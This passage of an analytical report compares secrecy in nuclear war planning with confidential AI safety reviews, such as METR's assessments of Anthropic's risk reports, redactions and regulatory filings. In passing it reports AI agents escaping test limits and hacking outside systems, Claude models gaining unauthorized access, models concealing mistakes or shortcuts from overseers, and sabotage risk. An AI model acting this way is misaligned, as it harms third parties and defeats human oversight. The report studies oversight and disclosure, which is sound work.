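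Eisenhower's secret delegation to theater commanders, which Ellsberg described to Bundy, is an even harder case. Revealing it might have strengthened deterrence, because Soviet leaders would have known that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It might also have frightened them into striking first in a crisis. Bostrom suggests that both superpowers may have kept their intentions somewhat ambiguous because uncertainty made some threats more effective. The names of the commanders and the exact conditions were clearly worth hiding. But the fact of delegation mattered most to both Soviet leaders and American voters, so separating it from those details does little to settle whether it should have been disclosed. Under the test, though, Kennedy's own advisers clearly should not have had to depend on a visiting analyst to learn of it.

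### A dangerous recipe and a failed safety test

Suppose an AI laboratory finds a series of prompts that makes its model give instructions for producing a dangerous virus. If the laboratory published the prompts, an adversary could use them the same day, and nobody could take them back. Apart from adversaries, secrecy would mainly hinder biologists who might show that the instructions don't work, and other laboratories whose models may have the same weakness. The laboratory should therefore withhold the prompts from the public but give them to a few outside specialists. The specialists could catch a false alarm, which matters because a company might exaggerate a danger to make its model look more powerful.

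The laboratory could then publish a general statement that the model gives this kind of help and describe the measures taken in response. Even that could be an attention hazard if attackers learned from it which model to try. The specialists would judge that risk better than the laboratory's press office.

A failed safety test, by contrast, should usually be disclosed. Suppose a developer promised not to release a model that conceals its mistakes from testers, and then found its model doing so. Knowing this would help an attacker very little, but it would be useful to regulators, customers and the developer's own employees, any of whom might object to a release. Most of the harm from disclosure would be to the developer's reputation. The developer should therefore publish what the test measured, how the model failed and how serious the failure was. If the failure involved a way around the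 model's safeguards, the developer could withhold the working method until it had fixed the problem.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out options for publishing the results when outside evaluators work inside an AI company. At one extreme, the public never learns that the assessment took place. Another option is an agreement that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. This is much better than hiding the assessment, because legislators and journalists would know what to ask about. But the company could still conceal a failure that the public had good reason to know about.

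If the developer can't fix the failure and millions of people already use the model, a public warning would reach users and attackers at the same time. The three questions don't determine how long to delay the warning. A deadline agreed before the test would at least prevent a temporary delay from becoming permanent.

The test also works poorly for the kind of research MIRI was doing. MIRI worried that a harmless-looking insight might lead to a dangerous one five or ten years later, so in 2018 nobody could have said what an adversary would do with such an insight. A holder who treats every unknown use as dangerous will publish nothing, but ignoring unknown uses will sometimes lead to publishing something terrible. MIRI could still have answered the second and third questions, and released its costs and the general type of work it was doing.

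The answers also depend on who gives them. When General Power complained about the Navy's war game, he was judging the danger of a study that criticized his own plan. He could easily have listed things a Soviet officer might do with the results. He was much less likely to notice who would lose the chance to object, because he thought the Navy's objections were invalid. The people who can best answer the second question are often those who aren't allowed to know the secret, and someone who knows it may be unable to ask them without revealing it. A reviewer with a clearance and no stake in the plan can partly answer for them.

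## Confidential safety work at AI laboratories and think tanks

AI laboratories have begun to show some of their secrets to reviewers who did not help build their models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave an unredacted report to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. The report assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto anything METR wrote about the report. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which criticizes the company's reasoning and gives an opinion on what Anthropic hid from other readers.

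### What laboratories and think tanks withhold

Most of what AI safety organizations keep confidential falls into five groups:

- Unreleased models: companies use some of their most capable models internally before they sell them, and only staff and invited testers can examine these.
- Parts of risk reports: a company publishes its argument that a model is safe enough but removes some of the evidence.
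- Test methods: evaluators keep many tests private, partly because a later model could learn the answers from a published test. METR's review drew on several evaluations that METR had not released.
- Security details: a description of a company's defenses could help someone steal its models.
- Think-tank studies: an institute may judge a study too dangerous to publish, or a government may classify it.

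Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, labeling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It still considered the redactions reasonable. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and publishing them would not have told the public much more about the risk.

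Nine months later Anthropic withheld much more from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development (R&D), which matters because people may have less time to notice and fix problems if AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the redacted evidence exists and roughly what much of it concerns. If Ellsberg is right about the JSCP, Kennedy's appointees knew less than that about the war plan when they took office.

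Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." As with Conjecture's list of secrets, an outsider can't tell how much the redactions protect the public and how much they protect the business.

Think tanks withhold some studies by choice and others because the government requires it. MIRI decided for itself which of its research was too risky to release. When an institute such as RAND writes a classified study for the US government, officials decide who may read it, and the institute can't publish it even if its researchers consider it harmless. Think tanks also have to explain themselves less often than laboratories do, because customers will ask about a model that a company announced and never sold, but nobody outside a think tank may know that a withheld study exists. The Pentagon study of weapons' side effects might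 have left no public trace if John Morse had not described it in 1957.

### METR's access and terms

METR's access has varied widely. In a 2025 pilot, METR received an unredacted Anthropic risk report and a draft of the company's internal review of it, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. METR could read these models' raw "chains of thought," the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with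 staff.

The companies' power over what METR published varied too.

| Assessment | What the company could do | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, early 2026 | Veto the review or redact it | METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the public report | METR noted only redactions that it thought highly relevant |
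| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact it | Anthropic made no redactions |
| R&D acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

METR acknowledged that the terms of its four-company pilot did not provide "robust accountability." Any company could have left before approving the use of its information, without METR telling the public. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment calls, though an editor might make the same cuts in any report.

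METR had the skill to find weaknesses. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR found in another Anthropic document that five of them had at first thought this likely or already possible, and that all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended more rigorous tests than a survey of 16 people.

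Anyone could have found that problem because both documents were public, but other findings required access. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological flaws, and that an automated scan for bad incentives in training had failed on 4 percent of the training environments. It added that staff had checked those environments and found nothing especially worrying. Some private answers persuaded METR to drop its objections, and readers have to trust that those answers were good.

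METR had much less authority than access or skill. Anthropic revised the sabotage report after reading METR's draft, and METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of a different risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed. But METR could only recommend changes to Anthropic's practices, such as monitoring close to 100 percent of the company's use of Claude Code, a programming tool, instead of 10 percent.

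SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers such reviews close to worthless as a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and entirely dependent on its permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also says that several companies it has assessed provide it with model access and tokens (credit for using the models), which it needs for its research.

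Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But in November, two months after Gyges wrote, METR's reports contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company. This is some evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public.

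### A figure just under two

The disagreement concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which had a public and a private version. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

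That is only 1.5 percent below two, and nobody can measure AI's effect on research that precisely. METR later estimated a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving, at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not indicate that the company thought it might be wrong.

Anthropic may have considered its central estimate a fair summary, but it omitted the unwelcome admission that the speedup might exceed two. The Joint Chiefs omitted a similarly unwelcome qualification, a sentence about American damage, from their answers to McNamara in June 1961. A rival developer might have used Anthropic's detailed measurements but could have done very little with the admission, so Anthropic could have published it and withheld the measurements.

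In this case, METR's access allowed it to correct the public record. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, about three months after the risk report.

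In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that access for a few evaluators is not enough. Cotra argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A good score on a behavioral test may show only that the developer taught the model to pass such tests. Companies also don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards.

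An accountant can check a company's private books because accountants have already agreed on the rules. Someone evaluating AI risk confidentially has to invent many of the rules during the review, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether those rules were good. The SIOP's damage estimates had a similar weakness, since adding another reviewer trained to think about blast would not have helped account for fire damage.

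### Legislators and government testers

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. A week later, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full text (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

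Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that a good reason for not publishing commercial information "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee that scrutinizes the industry. The main issue in the dispute, which was unresolved on December 5, is the difference between keeping the report from competitors and keeping it from an overseer. White's reasons mainly concern competitors. They could justify refusing the committee only if its members or staff might leak the report, and White did not claim that they might.

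Congress could go further and subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, endorsed the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human help.) He would have liked fewer redactions in the report but thought them acceptable if they were necessary to get it at all. Members of Congress who obtained the evidence would still need help interpreting it because, according to METR, even specialists saw several plausible explanations for much of it.

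Government testing institutes have that skill but may lack access. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute, tests models from several companies before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) in Semafor. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future. Ruberry also noted growing concern about how little the Trump administration had disclosed about its AI security framework.

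Three months later a member of Parliament asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. In the answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore described the institute's relationship with Anthropic as strong and said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment." This could be true even if the institute had missed one model, but a member who read only the answer would not have learned about the September refusal. The refusal also suggests that the institute had no power to insist.

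### Confidential filings

Legislatures have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models, though most of its reporting duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

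SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The office mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, so it may need outside help to judge whether an assessment is sound. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model because the assessment is unconvincing.

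The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, works in a similar way. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most advanced models, and publish a summary if this is necessary to deal with the risks. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 it has let the European Commission demand documents, evaluate models and, in serious cases, restrict their sale. This gives the Commission more formal authority than METR, the British institute or California has.

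Several governments draw on the same small pool of experts. METR assists the European AI Office, partners with the UK institute, and belongs to a US government consortium and a California task force on cybersecurity. This lets more governments use scarce expertise, but they may all miss the problems that METR misses.

Some legislators doubt that the present rules are enough. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the minister for AI what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

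### Employees who disagree

Employees may know about problems that neither an evaluator nor a regulator has thought to look for. Companies have sometimes made it costly for them to speak. In May 2024 Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. This is similar to the Pentagon order Ellsberg described, which was to hide the JSCP, including its name. OpenAI dropped these terms after Piper's report.

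SB 53 now bars AI developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate, and it protects those employees from retaliation. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on other laws. They don't cover disclosures to newspapers. This reporting process resembles cleared review more than publication, because the employee can take a complaint to an official who may investigate but has no duty to tell the public.

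Outsiders can compare companies' written policies more easily than their conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, grades companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index's survey includes 16 questions about whistleblowing and six about outside testing before release. Companies answer the survey themselves, so a good written policy doesn't show that employees feel safe using it. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an investigation later in 2026 partly addresses this problem by letting employees share confidential information with the investigators.

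### Four disclosures in late 2026

That investigation concerns three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that it had found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

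Anthropic's longer account in September corrected the July one in two ways. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered that its first search had missed some runs, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR's involvement thus helped expose an error before METR reported anything.

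*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published in October, reports a smaller failure at Google. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of giving them up. Google used the mistake to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The lesson is useful to other developers and does Google little harm, which may have made it easier to publish.

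The public learned from the press in September that OpenAI had decided to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI had no product to warn customers about, but other developers might have learned from a full account of why it held the model back.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Readers need to know the test conditions as well as the success rate. For example, a model that breaks into a simulated network with no active defenders might fail against a well-defended company.

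| Disclosure | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Its explanation of the most serious incident, against a transcript it published | The search of 481 million transcripts |
| Google, October | Whether a similar penalty has the same effect on a model with public weights | The original training run |
| OpenAI, September | The behavior of models it released | GPT-6.1 Astra and the reasons for shelving it |
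| UK AI Security Institute, December | Whether the conclusions fit the stated test conditions | The results themselves, without access like the institute's |

Anthropic's publication of a transcript stands out because it let critics examine the evidence and dispute the company's interpretation. That interpretation had already changed once, and other researchers can now look for a third explanation. However, they could not check most of the search, in which Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

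### How far the comparison with the war plan goes

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and Gyges compares them with accountants. Neither draws a parallel with nuclear war planning. This report infers that parallel from the two histories, which differ greatly.

Anyone can test a released AI model, whereas even the planners in Omaha could not test the SIOP without fighting a nuclear war. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. AI insiders have also been much freer to speak. In September, Amodei publicly called for companies to slow development, while Kistiakowsky could share his warnings about SIOP-62 only with people who had clearances.

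Competition is another difference. The United States had one nuclear war plan, and after 1961 the Joint Chiefs restricted who could run war games against it. Several companies now build advanced AI models, and each has a reason to find faults in the others' models. But competition also gives them a reason to hide evidence, as the redactions in METR's report show, and METR gave up some of the benefit of competition by being reluctant to invite comparisons.

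AI companies also have no single plan for anyone to approve. SIOP-62 lasted more than a year, so a reviewer had time to criticize it before its replacement took effect. A laboratory may finish another model while reviewers are still working on the last one. METR's judgment about the models of July 15 came 16 weeks later, in November. A mistake about one model is therefore less likely to survive unchanged for decades, but a bad assessment method could carry over from model to model, as the planners' rules, which counted only blast damage, did from plan to plan.

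Confidential AI safety work most resembles nuclear war planning in that the people who do the work largely choose who reviews it. General Power directed the official war games of his own plan, and Anthropic decides whether METR may examine its research and on what terms. Anthropic, though it keeps this control, has allowed much more criticism than Power did. It let METR publish objections and invited an investigation of its own failures, while Power had his war-game records destroyed.

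Internal models are the closest equivalent to the hidden target list. Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the internal models made that argument untenable. Outsiders could therefore have tested every released model carefully and still misjudged how fast the technology was improving. Similarly, NRDC could calculate the effects of a nuclear attack on Russia but could not learn what the planners intended to hit.

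Secrecy can also make hidden evidence look stronger than it is. Mowshowitz read METR as implying that the full case for rapid acceleration was stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that its staff and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material. Readers of a redacted AI risk report could easily overrate what they can't see, as participants in the experiments by Travers and colleagues overrated secret information.
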